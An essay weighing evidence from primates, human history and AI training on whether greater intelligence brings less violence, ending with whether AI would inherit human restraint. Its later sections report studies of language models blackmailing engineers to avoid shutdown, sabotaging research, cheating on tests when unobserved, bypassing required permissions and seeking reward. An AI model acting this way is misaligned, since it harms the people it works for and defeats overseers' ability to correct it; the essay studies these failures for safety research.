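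Researchers usually attribute the difference in killing between chimpanzees and bonobos to food and female power. Bonobos live where food is more plentiful and evenly spread, and they don't share their forests with gorillas, so females can stay together and form alliances against aggressive males. *Comparisons of between-group differentiation in male kinship between bonobos and chimpanzees* describes bonobo groups often mixing and feeding together when they meet. Males may therefore have less territory to defend. Intelligence could still affect aggression, but here other causes made a very large difference without it.

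### Killing across mammals

*The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (Gómez, Verdú and colleagues, 2016) compared 1,024 mammal species by the share of deaths caused by members of the same species. The average was about 0.3 per cent. Killing within a species was more common in social and territorial species than in solitary and non-territorial ones.

They also predicted a figure for humans from our place in the family tree, a little like guessing someone's height from the heights of their relatives, with more weight on close relatives. The prediction was 2 per cent, nearly seven times the average for mammals. They estimated 2.3 per cent for the earliest primates and 1.8 per cent for the ancestor of the apes. If these estimates are roughly right, killing became common in our lineage long before our ancestors had large brains.

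Comparisons across living species don't support either answer. Whales, many of which have very large brains, rarely seem to kill each other. But lemurs have small brains for primates, and in some lemur species as many as 17 per cent of deaths are caused by other members of the species, Engelhaupt (2016) reports in *How Human Violence Stacks Up Against Other Killer Animals*. The figures for whales may be too low. The dolphin biologist Richard Connor told Engelhaupt that a dolphin could swim away from a fight apparently unhurt and then die of internal bleeding.

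Wrangham's main objection is that the totals combine different kinds of killing. Most primates that kill their own kind usually kill infants, whereas humans often kill adults, as only a few other mammals do, including wolves, lions and spotted hyenas. An average for primates could therefore match the human figure even though humans are unusual in how often they kill adults. Ferguson, quoted in Horgan's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, adds that a prediction of 2 per cent doesn't show that humans inherited an urge to kill. It could equally reflect an ability to kill that we use only in some circumstances.

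A later study, *Killing conspecific adults in mammals* (Gómez, Verdú and González-Megías, 2021), looked only at killings of animals past infancy. It found that males killed in 37 per cent of species with antlers, large canines or other weapons for fighting rivals, compared with 16 per cent of species without them. Most of this killing seems to be a by-product of fights over mates. The study found records of deliberate killing in only 47 species: 24 rodents, 13 primates and 10 carnivores. The rodents show that deliberate killing does not require a large brain. There are about five times as many rodent species as primate species, so deliberate killing looks more common in primates, but researchers also watch primates much more closely. The analysis did not include brain size.

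Everyday quarrelling is also a poor guide to whether a species kills, as the bonobos suggest. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, collected data on five kinds of aggression in 100 types of primate. Adults killed infants in 65 per cent of them, killed adults from other groups in 22 per cent, and killed adults from their own group in 19 per cent. Species that killed adults from other groups also tended to kill adults from their own, with a correlation of about 0.5. But species that often threatened, chased or hit each other were not clearly more likely to kill. The margins of error were wide enough to allow a moderate relationship in either direction, so this evidence is weaker than one might expect from such a large sample of species.

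Majolo and colleagues point out that killing an adult is dangerous, and that it helps if attackers can cooperate, plan an ambush and judge how large a group they need. Greater intelligence should make all three easier.

### Larger brains, more quarrels and more deceit

*Large brains and groups associated with high rates of agonism in primates* (Cowl and Shultz, 2017) is the most direct test of how brain size relates to aggression. It uses records of conflict between females in 45 wild populations of 23 primate species, where conflict includes threats and giving way to a rival as well as attacks. Females in larger-brained species had more conflicts, even after accounting for group size.

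They found no relationship between brain size and the rate of conflict between any two females. That rate was lower in larger groups, where a female can have more conflicts in total but fewer with each of the others. For example, a female who has one conflict an hour in a group with four other females has 0.25 an hour with each. If she has two an hour in a group with 19 others, she has about 0.1 an hour with each.

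The result depends on few species. The study counts several populations of the same baboon species separately, although it gives them all the same brain size. It also excludes males, who do most of the killing. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that larger brains make primates more peaceful.

Primates with larger brains also tend to deceive more. According to *Deception as a Derived Function of Language*, one chimpanzee heard a rival approaching from behind and moved his lips to get rid of his fearful grin before he turned round. In 2004 Richard Byrne and Nadia Corp compared how often researchers had recorded deception in 18 primate species. After adjusting for how much each species had been studied, they found that those with a larger neocortex deceived more often.

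Byrne and Corp took this as support for the theory that primates evolved greater intelligence partly because it helped them compete with each other. According to the theory, an animal that remembers who is allied with whom and predicts what its rivals will do can win more food and mates. Its descendants then face more intelligent rivals, so even greater intelligence becomes an advantage.

Other biologists think diet mattered more, because fruit is harder to find than leaves. Alex DeCasien and two colleagues found in 2017 that diet predicted brain size in primates better than group size did. Dunbar and Shultz, who favour a social explanation, describe the debate in *Four errors and a fallacy* as increasingly polarised and blame most of it on conceptual mistakes.

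Even the social theory doesn't imply that intelligent animals are violent, since a monkey that hides food from a stronger rival avoids a fight. Cooperation may also encourage deceit. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* uses a mathematical model to show that when animals cooperate only with partners who cooperate in return, an animal that can fake cooperation has an advantage. As the model predicts, primates with more forms of cooperation also deceive more often. Intelligence could therefore make a species better at both cooperating and cheating.

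### Tameness without greater intelligence

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia. In each generation his team chose the animals that were least fearful and aggressive towards people, without selecting for intelligence. After a few decades, many of the foxes wagged their tails and licked the experimenters' hands.

The tame foxes seem to have gained one social skill. Brian Hare and colleagues reported in 2005 that tame fox cubs followed a person's pointing to find hidden food as well as puppies did, and better than ordinary farm foxes. Perhaps less fearful animals pay more attention to people. If so, low aggression improved the foxes' performance on the test, rather than intelligence reducing their aggression.

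Dogs, pigs and sheep have smaller brains than wild relatives of the same body size, often by a fifth or more. This suggests that a species can become tamer as its brain shrinks. But when Erin Hecht and colleagues scanned 30 fox brains in 2021, they found that the brains of foxes bred for tameness had not shrunk. Both these foxes and foxes bred for aggression had more grey matter than ordinary farm foxes. Selective breeding can therefore change temperament a lot without shrinking the brain.

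Animals that are tame towards people aren't necessarily peaceful with their own species either. *Intra-Group Lethal Gang Aggression in Domestic Pigs (Sus scrofa domesticus)* describes farmers' reports of groups of pigs suddenly killing a pig they had lived with.

### Did humans tame themselves?

Hare and Wrangham think that bonobos and humans went through a similar process without a breeder, which they call self-domestication. In bonobos, females may have preferred less aggressive males and joined forces against the others. Bryon and colleagues found that male bonobos were about as aggressive as male chimpanzees, which counts against the hypothesis. Hare conceded to The New York Times that it needs refinement, but argued that the main difference remains, which is that chimpanzees kill each other and bonobos don't.

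Chimpanzees attack members of their own communities hundreds of times as often as people do, according to a 2006 comparison by Wrangham, Wilson and Martin Muller. But chimpanzees and hunter-gatherers kill members of other groups at similar rates, as *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* notes. Wrangham concludes from this contrast that humans are low in reactive aggression, which lets us sit calmly among strangers on a train, but high in proactive aggression, such as planning a war.

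He attributes humans' low reactive aggression to executions. A violent male chimpanzee can dominate his group through strength, but once our ancestors could talk, weaker men could secretly agree to kill a bully at little risk to themselves. Henderson's *The Distinctiveness of Human Aggression* lists arrogance, bullying, random violence, and monopolising food and sexual partners as the offences. Konner's *A Bold New Theory Proposes That Humans Tamed Themselves* (2019) likewise summarises the theory as domestication by killing off violent males. Over thousands of generations, hot-tempered men would have left fewer children, and the executioners would have passed on their ability to plan a killing together.

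On this account, intelligence helped make humans calmer, but only by making planned violence more effective, as victims became better at killing bullies. The theory is plausible, and it explains how one species can be both so calm and so deadly. However, much of the evidence for executions comes from recent small-scale societies, and we don't know how common executions were 200,000 years ago.

Some supporters also cite evidence that human brains have shrunk, as those of many domestic animals did. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that our brains became smaller about 3,000 years ago. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no decrease in the past 30,000 years. They objected that more than half of the skulls came from the last century and few came from the period in question. DeSilva's team replied in 2023 that brains had shrunk, but left the date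 open. Even if brains did shrink, that would not show that people became less intelligent, because brain size and IQ are only weakly correlated among living people.

### A better data set

Comparisons between species can show that intelligence is not enough to make a species peaceful, and that a species can become tamer without becoming more intelligent. They can't yet show whether intelligence has a smaller effect of its own, because the studies with good records of aggression have little data on intelligence.

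Majolo and colleagues' data would be a good starting point because they are public and distinguish different kinds of aggression. They show whether each species has ever killed, but not how often, and they include no measure of intelligence.

Evan MacLean and colleagues produced a suitable measure in 2014 by testing self-control in 36 species of mammals and birds. Animals first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. They then had to resist reaching straight for the food when the tube was transparent. Species with larger brains generally did better.

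Researchers could give this test and others to many more of the 100 primates, and count attacks and killings per year of observation. They would also have to record whether attackers had been provoked or had sought out a victim, because self-control should reduce impulsive attacks but might help with an ambush. A cruder version of the analysis could use brain size instead of test results, and would need no new fieldwork because brain sizes are already available for many of these species.

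## Has better reasoning reduced violence and cruelty over time?

People kill each other much less often than they did in the Middle Ages, and better reasoning probably helped. But other causes, such as stronger governments, explain much of the decline, and people now kill far more animals than ever. Comparing people across history avoids one weakness of comparing species, because human genes have changed little in the last few centuries while schooling and knowledge have changed enormously.

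### The escalator of reason

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker attributes part of the fall in violence to an "escalator of reason", a metaphor he took from the philosopher Peter Singer. He argues that as schooling spreads and people use symbols more in work and leisure, they get better at abstract thinking, which raises their test scores and helps them see a quarrel from the other side. Someone who gives reasons why it is bad to hurt him will struggle to explain why the same reasons don't protect everyone else. As more people think like this, they turn against slavery, torture and wars over a king's pride. Reasoning also discredits false beliefs used to excuse violence, such as the belief that Jews poisoned wells.

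Psychologists call the rise in IQ scores the Flynn effect. The philosopher James Flynn noticed in the early 1980s that test publishers kept having to reset the average because each generation answered more questions correctly. By Pinker's figures, an average teenager in 2011 would have had an IQ of 130 by the standards of 1910.

The gains are largest on questions about abstract categories. People asked a century ago what dogs and rabbits have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, whereas people now say that both are mammals. Michael Shermer argues in Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* that the same skill helps people put strangers of another race in the same category as themselves. Pinker had called this a "moral Flynn effect" and said only that the idea "is not crazy".

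In western Europe, the homicide rate fell from about 40 per 100,000 people a year in the fourteenth century to 1.3 at the end of the twentieth. For a town of 10,000 people, that is a drop from four killings a year to one every seven or eight years.

However, most of this fall came before the rise in IQ scores. England's homicide rate was already below 2 per 100,000 in the nineteenth century, before IQ tests existed. The spread of reading may have made people more thoughtful by then, but Pinker himself attributes much of the early decline to kings and courts, which punished killers and gave people an alternative to revenge.

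It is also unclear how much more intelligent people have become. Taken literally, Pinker's figures imply that half the people of 1910 would meet today's usual IQ threshold for intellectual disability, which is hard to believe. Pinker accepts that the gains are in abstract reasoning, not general intelligence. If so, we can't assume that a 30-point rise over a century has the same effect on violence as a 30-point difference between two people alive today.

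*A review of The Better Angels of Our Nature*, in the Claremont Review of Books, objects that the gains seem small and mostly confined to the less intelligent half of the population. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because violence is most common among low scorers, so gains at the bottom should reduce it more than gains at the top.

### When scores and violence rose together

Between 1960 and 1980 the American homicide rate doubled, from about 5 to about 10 per 100,000, while test scores rose by about 3 points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. If intelligence entirely explains the gap in violent crime between Swedish brothers, and the Flynn effect works in the same way, the 6-point rise should have cut violent crime by about 15 per cent. Scores also rose in the first half of the century, which included both world wars. More recently, Norwegian men born after 1975 scored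 lower on the army's tests than those born just before, but homicide in Norway became rarer.

In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker accepts that violence has sometimes increased, such as during the crime wave of the 1960s, but replies that people later reversed each increase. That is a good defence of the claim that violence has fallen overall, but it doesn't show that better reasoning caused the reversals. The Claremont review suggests instead that prisons explain the fall in crime, since nearly 1 per cent of American adults were behind bars by 2011, a rate five to eight times higher than four decades earlier. Prisons can't be the whole explanation, because crime also fell in Canada in the 1990s without a similar rise in imprisonment.

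### Eleven presidents

Pinker also looked for the effect in individual leaders. He used the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's IQ estimates for 42 American presidents, comparing those for presidents since the Second World War with the deaths in wars the country fought under them. He found a correlation of −0.45, with each extra IQ point corresponding to 13,440 fewer battle deaths. Pinker added that it would be more accurate to say that the three most intelligent of these presidents, Kennedy, Carter and Clinton, had kept the country out of destructive wars.

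Eleven presidents held office from Harry Truman to George W. Bush. With so few, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in six, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.83 to +0.21. If it were −0.2, researchers would need about 200 presidents to have a good chance of detecting it. Most of the deaths occurred in the Korean and Vietnam wars. Eisenhower inherited the war in Korea and Nixon the one in Vietnam, where Kennedy had sent thousands of military advisers before Johnson sent combat troops.

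The IQ figures are even less reliable than the sample. In *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership*, Simonton (2006) had an earlier researcher's IQ estimates for only eight presidents, none later than Ulysses Grant. He estimated the rest statistically from ratings of "intellectual brilliance" and of openness to experience, a personality trait that includes receptiveness to feelings and values. Carter rated slightly below Nixon for brilliance but scored 77 out of 100 for openness, against Nixon's 14. As a result, Carter's estimated IQ was 11 to 20 points higher than Nixon's, depending on the version of the estimate.

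Kennedy, Carter and Clinton were by far the most open of the 11, so Pinker's correlation may have more to do with personality than with intelligence. According to the Claremont review, Kennedy's estimated IQ was 156, but he scored 119 on an actual test. The comparison provides almost no evidence about whether intelligent leaders avoid war.

### Could the long peace be luck?

No two great powers have fought each other directly since the Korean War. Historians call the period since 1945 the Long Peace, but the worst wars are so rare that a long gap between them could be due to chance. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years. Those that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average. If such wars occur at random at that rate, there is about a 52 per cent chance of going 60 years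 without one. Adjusting earlier death tolls for the smaller populations of the time reduces the average gap to 35 years and the chance to about 18 per cent, which is still not very surprising. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the data are not evidence for or against a real change.

Pinker had already replied to an earlier essay by Taleb. In that reply, *Fooled by Belligerence*, he says he was describing the past, not predicting the future. He also points to evidence that doesn't depend on counting rare disasters. Rich countries had shortened military service, spent a smaller share of their income on their armies, and stopped planning wars against each other. Even if the decline in war were luck, he argues, the decline in homicide would not be, because killings are common enough for statisticians to measure the trend.

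Other statisticians disagree about war. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) examined battle deaths in 95 wars between states and found that the pattern most probably changed in 1950. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) also found a change around 1950, and others around the 1830s, 1910 and 1994.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset looked only at the largest quarter of wars. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) counts five of these between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. The University of Colorado Boulder (2018) reported his calculation that this relative peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before chance became an unlikely explanation. With so few large wars, though, his method could easily miss a real improvement.

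Even if war did change in 1950, better reasoning would not be the obvious cause. Test scores rose gradually, so a sudden change suggests something new at the time, such as nuclear weapons or America's alliances. Pinker doubts that nuclear weapons explain the peace, because countries without them have avoided war too. His example is Canada and Spain, which quarrelled over fishing in the 1990s without going to war. But both belong to NATO, so they were allies protected by American nuclear weapons.

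### Peaceable people and warlike states

Pinker gives reason only part of the credit for peace. In a talk reported by the World Bank, he also named trade, democracy and international institutions. These causes partly overlap with reason, since people had to devise courts and treaties before they could benefit from them. The evidence that trade promotes peace is disputed. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?*, which re-examines an earlier statistical study, finds no sign that trade makes wars between states less likely.

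The political scientist Braumoeller argues in *Reasons for Skepticism, Part II* that people can become more peaceable without wars becoming rarer. His example is Germany's mistaken belief in July 1914 that the other powers would stay out of the war. If Britain or Russia had seemed more warlike, Germany might have held Austria back. Braumoeller also describes Karl Marlantes, a Vietnam veteran who called in an air strike to protect a group of marines. Years later, Marlantes had come to see the soldiers burned in the strike as human beings, but wrote that he would do the same again.

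Braumoeller also objects that Pinker is selective about ideas. The Enlightenment produced many doctrines, not all of them peaceful, and counting only the peaceful ones as products of reason makes reason appear to bring peace.

Recent figures also make the decline in violence look less steady. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. About 244,600 people died in organised violence in 2025. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, reports that deliberate killings of civilians rose from 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025, mainly because of the war in Sudan.

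Uppsala University's figures imply that battles killed about 1.9 in every 100,000 people worldwide in 2025. In a talk about his book, Pinker gave a rate of 0.3 for 2005, so the rate has risen about sixfold. The 2025 rate is still far below the 60 per 100,000 a year that he gave for the twentieth century, but that figure includes genocides and man-made famines. People can't have become that much worse at reasoning in 20 years, so something else must have caused the rise.

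Some anthropologists question these comparisons because they use rates. A raid that kills 10 people in a village of 100 kills a tenth of the population, and a large country could hardly lose that share in a war. The Scientific American article *Steven Pinker* describes a study which found that as populations grow, the number of people killed in war rises but the share falls. Pinker replies that people wondering how likely they are to be killed should look at the rate. He is right, but a lower rate doesn't show that people have become less willing to fight.

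### Singer's expanding circle

Slaves, women and colonised peoples could argue, organise and sometimes fight back, so how people treat creatures that cannot do any of these things is a better test of whether reasoning makes people kinder.

Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning should lead us to care about people outside our own group. Evolution made our ancestors care about their relatives and their group. To settle disputes within the group, they had to give reasons that others could accept, and "because it benefits me" was not enough. But once people accept that their own interests matter no more than their neighbours', it is hard to explain why foreigners' interests should matter less. Singer thinks the same reasoning extends to any animal that can suffer.

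Some evidence suggests that intelligent people are more likely to follow the argument that far. *IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood* (Gale, Deary and colleagues, 2007) used data on 8,170 British people who took IQ tests at age 10 and described their diets at 30. The odds of being vegetarian were 1.38 times as high for each 15 extra IQ points, or 1.20 times as high after adjusting for sex, social class and qualifications.

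The effect is small in absolute terms. If 4.5 per cent of people with an IQ of 100 were vegetarian, the larger ratio would imply about 8 per cent at an IQ of 130, so most people at that level would still eat meat. A third of the self-described vegetarians also said they ate fish or chicken, and some vegetarians may have given up meat for their health.

### Chickens and mammoths

The number of animals people kill has grown much faster than the number of vegetarians. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that people slaughtered about 7 billion chickens in 1961, roughly two per person, and about 75 billion in 2022, roughly nine per person. Most now spend their lives in crowded sheds. Hardly anyone involved wants to hurt chickens, but people have replaced some of their beef with chicken because it is cheaper and seems healthier. Since one cow provides as much meat as well over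 100 chickens, this greatly increases the number of animals that suffer.

Pinker's book discusses factory farming in a section on animal rights, which also describes declines in hunting and in cruelty to laboratory animals. He answers "maybe, but maybe not" to the question of whether everyone will eventually become vegetarian.

Early humans did even more lasting harm to large mammals. Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky estimated in 2006 that Australia and the Americas lost roughly 70 to 90 per cent of their large mammal genera (groups of closely related species), mostly after people arrived. Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, lost about 20 per cent. Researchers dispute how much a changing climate contributed, but many of these animals had survived earlier climate changes.

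The hunters need not have intended this. If a mammoth population could grow by 2 per cent a year and people killed 3 per cent of it each year, it would shrink by about 1 per cent a year. Few hunters would notice, but after 700 years fewer than one in a thousand mammoths would be left. Our ancestors were intelligent enough to make spears and cooperate in killing mammoths, but they had no records that would have shown them the decline.

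People with better records have sometimes stopped hunting animals. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, and several species have since recovered. Whales couldn't retaliate or offer anything in return, so this is evidence that people can show restraint towards the powerless. But stopping required fairly little sacrifice, since petroleum and vegetable oils had already replaced whale oil for most purposes.

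### Which comparison fits a superintelligence?

Aaronson's case for optimism relies on the moral progress people have made in how they treat each other, but Pinker's own argument suggests this may be the wrong comparison. He says reason tends to produce nonviolence when the reasoner cares about its own well-being and lives among other reasoners who can affect that well-being and understand its arguments. Humans meet both conditions with each other but not the second with chickens, which can't argue with us or do us much harm. If a superintelligence became so powerful that nothing we did could affect it, it would have no more need to justify itself to us than we have to justify ourselves to chickens.

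The comparison with animals is imperfect, and some differences are reassuring. Unlike animals, we can explain what we want, and an AI could understand us, though it might not care. An AI would have no reason to farm us for food. It would be more likely to want our land or energy, so the mammoths, or the mice in the ploughed field, are a closer parallel than the chickens.

Other differences make the comparison too hopeful. McCluskey used cats and chickens as examples, but a commenter on Bayesian Investor replied that ants might better reflect the likely gap in intelligence. The commenter added that people recognise something of themselves in animals because we evolved in similar ways, and that children grow up with pets and stories about talking animals. An AI would not share that history, although it might pick up some of the same sympathy from our writing.

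The most important difference is that people make AI systems, whereas chickens had no part in making humans. People choose what an AI learns from and which behaviour to reward, so they have a chance to make it care about weaker beings before it becomes powerful.

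## Which causes of human restraint would an AI have?

Foresight and an understanding of people are abilities, so a very capable AI would have them without any special effort from its developers. But it would care about others only if its training led it to. Because developers decide how to train an AI, they may be able to give it some of the restraints that humans have. Experiments so far suggest that training can make an AI's aims better or worse, depending on how developers do it.

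At least seven causes could help explain why more intelligent people are less often violent:

| | What it needs in order to work | Would an AI have it? | As capability grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impulse control** | An urge to hurt, and a brake on it | The brake, probably | Fewer outbursts |
| **Foresight** | Harm that leads to something the agent dislikes | Yes, but its goals decide what it dislikes | Fewer rash harms, better planned ones |
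| **Lawful options** | A harmless way to get the same thing | Often | Less need to cheat on any given task |
| **Fear of punishment** | Likely detection, and something to lose | While people can monitor and correct it | Weaker if it learns to avoid detection |
| **Understanding others** | Knowledge of what people want and feel | Yes | Fewer misunderstandings, better manipulation |
| **Caring about others** | Other people's welfare as a final goal | Only if training produces it | No clear prediction |
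| **Moral reasoning** | Sound moral judgement, and a motive to follow it | The judgement, probably | Better judgement, not necessarily better conduct |

### Self-control and foresight

Self-control matters only to an agent with urges to control. Most of the evidence about people concerns self-control, since researchers link low intelligence mainly to reactive aggression. A language model has no adrenaline, but it may return abuse because one insult usually leads to another in the vast number of written quarrels it learned from. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, has more chance to reject a bad reply. So AI will probably become more even-tempered as it improves.

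But the worry about AI mostly concerns harm that it would plan or cause as a side effect. A farmer who destroys mouse nests while ploughing, for example, is already calm, so more self-control wouldn't prevent the harm. Suppose that 80 per cent of human violence is reactive, and that some gain in intelligence halves reactive violence without affecting the rest. Total violence would fall by 40 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the harm an AI might do is reactive, the same change would reduce the total by 2.5 per cent.

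Foresight restrains people who would regret the consequences of violence, such as prison or the sight of someone they have hurt. An AI could foresee consequences at least as well as we can, but its goals would determine whether those consequences counted against a plan. The higher-scoring students in the repeated prisoner's dilemma kept cooperating because cheating would have left them worse off. An AI that wanted only paperclips would predict the deaths of people in its way just as accurately, but the prediction would give it no reason to stop. Greater foresight should therefore make an AI safer if its goals are good and more dangerous if they are bad.

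### Lawful work and punishment

Intelligent people can often get what they want without breaking the law. An AI has no salary to protect, but if it can repair a program properly, it too has no need to cheat, for example by tampering with the tests that check the repair. Suppose an AI can finish half of its tasks honestly and cheats on the rest. If it improves until it can finish 90 per cent of them honestly, it will cheat on only 10 per cent. But people will then give it harder tasks. Once it can again finish only half of them honestly, it will cheat as often as before, and probably on work that matters more.

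Punishment deters an agent that has something to lose and expects to get caught. An AI can't go to prison, but people can retrain it or switch it off, and either would interfere with most goals it might have. A low score during training also works somewhat like a punishment, since it makes the behaviour that earned it less common. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could pass a programming test by writing in the expected answers. The model solves the problem honestly because it works out that a grader would probably notice, so it might cheat when it expects nobody to check.

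### Beyond the human range

Deterrence could work throughout the human range of intelligence and fail above it. Suppose a crime brings a gain of 10 and getting caught brings a loss of 50, so the crime is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 20 per cent. One man has a 60 per cent chance of getting caught but thinks it is 10 per cent, so he commits the crime. A more intelligent man has a 40 per cent chance, knows it, and does not commit the crime. An agent far more intelligent than either has a 5 per cent chance, also knows it, and commits the crime. A researcher who studied only the two men would conclude that intelligence prevents crime.

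If the trend in the Swedish conscripts' records continued at higher IQs, adding 100 IQ points would reduce a man's risk of a violent conviction from 6.6 per cent to about 1 in 37,000. But most of those 100 points lie above the range in which the Swedish test could distinguish between men, so the records can't confirm the lower figure. A forecast for AI based on them would have to assume that the trend continues beyond that range.

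The larger gap in the evidence is that everyone in the Swedish records had a human brain, a childhood, and a body that the police could lock up. Intelligence might reduce violence only in combination with these. Data on people can't settle this, even perfect data on geniuses, because all people have all three.

### Understanding people and caring about them

Language models know a lot about what people want and what hurts them, because so much writing is about both. This knowledge should prevent harm from misunderstood requests. It would also help an AI that wanted to deceive or threaten someone, since an effective threat depends on knowing what the victim fears. In humans, understanding and sympathy usually develop together, but even there intelligence is only weakly linked to callousness.

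Caring about people would restrain an AI even when it could gain by harming them and expected no one to find out. Moral reasoning could also restrain it, if it had a motive to act on its conclusions. If the orthogonality thesis is right, greater capability doesn't guarantee that an AI will have either the care or the motive. The case for expecting them has to rest on how developers build the AI.

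### What models could learn from human writing

The best argument that human restraint would transfer to AI is that a language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and may absorb human values along with human knowledge. That writing expresses values as well as facts, since people seldom describe a murder as neutrally as the weather. To predict what a nurse or a judge will write next, a model has to represent what nurses and judges care about as well as what they know.

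A model might inherit the human correlation between intelligence and restraint from its training text. If careful, knowledgeable writers also tend to be considerate, then training a model to write like them could make it more considerate. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes AI assistants that express joy after solving a tricky coding problem and distress when users badger them to behave unethically. Claude, the company's own assistant, once promised to bring employees their snacks and described the blazer and tie it would be wearing. Probably nobody trained it to say that. If models pick up this much of human character without anyone intending it, they may also pick up some of our scruples. More capable models should then be better at playing a decent character, and their conduct should improve with their abilities.

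However, human writing is also full of clever villains, many of them machines. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They mostly blame the models' safety training, which consisted largely of ordinary chats and did not cover tasks in which a model uses tools and acts on its own. They suggest that in these unfamiliar situations, the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

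Learning from human text therefore gives a model many possible characters, good and bad. Greater capability doesn't seem to have made the good ones more likely. Kutasov and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4, the larger model of that generation, was more prone to this misconduct than Sonnet 4.

### Teaching a model the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several ways of improving Sonnet 4. They measured how often it took a harmful action in three kinds of scenario, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They measured the training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

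| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 22% |
| **Declining to do harm in similar scenarios** | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| **The same, with more reasoning about ethics** | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| **The same, with more examples** | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| **Advising people who face ethical dilemmas** | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

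The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting almost exactly the temptations it would face in the test, but it hardly improved. They then generated new examples with an added instruction, for instance to be transparent and respect society's rules, and removed the instruction before training. The AI in these examples behaved no better, but it more often discussed why the harmful act would be wrong. Training on these examples reduced the rate of harm much further.

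The advice conversations were even more effective for their length, though they least resembled the test. In them, a person faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude had revised each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19 per cent.

All these versions started from the same model, so the differences come from the kind of training, not from capability. They also bear on the dispute about whether moral reasoning leads to moral conduct. Dung gives the example of a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice and ignores it. But after Sonnet 4 learned to give better advice, it largely stopped blackmailing people in situations where it was acting and not just advising. Moral reasoning and moral conduct therefore seem to be connected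 in a model that has learned from human writing. However, the model was already intelligent enough to discuss ethics before the extra training, and that had not been enough to prevent the blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model can learn to pass a particular test without improving much elsewhere. Training on imitations of the test scenarios didn't reduce misconduct on a separate automated audit, whereas the model trained on advice did best on that audit overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained partly on such imitations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

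In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of the documents lasted through further training, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour. They don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

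Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI got a similar result, also by changing the kind of training, using rewards to teach good behaviour directly. They built realistic situations, in fields such as health, science and education, that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, and mixed a small number of these into a model's ordinary training. According to OpenAI, the model improved on dozens of other tests, including tests of deception and harmful advice, even when the added situations came from a single field.

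### Rewarding whatever scores well

The main argument against transfer is that developers don't only train models on human writing, but also reward them for completing tasks. These rewards strengthen whatever behaviour scores well, whether or not a decent person would do it.

Suppose an AI agent proceeds without a required permission in 10 per cent of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent of the time, and each round of training adjusts the share of each kind in proportion to its success rate. The agent will proceed without permission in 18 per cent of attempts after one round, 31 per cent after two and 47 per cent after three. This happens because the grader, the automated process that scores its work, checks only whether it finished the task, even though no one told it to ignore permissions.

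Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this kind of effect "trait hitchhiking". They show that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes it, so something like natural selection happens within a single model's training as well as among rival systems. In the simplest form of the equation, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. In the example, the covariance is 0.036 and average success is 0.44, so the share of attempts that ignore permissions rises by about 0.08 in the first round, from 10 to 18 per cent. When Soubki and colleagues trained language models by reward, the equation's estimates closely matched the changes in the models' traits.

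According to the equation, honesty would spread just as readily if honest attempts scored better. The traits that spread depend on what the rewards favour, so the equation gives no general reason to expect training to make models either ruthless or kind.

### Aiming at the score

A model might also learn to aim for a high score itself. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards proper work, such a model behaves the same as one that aims to do the job properly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what models believe about the grader.

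Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. None of the documents described how an AI behaves, so neither copy could imitate an example from them. Each copy then worked on a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor.

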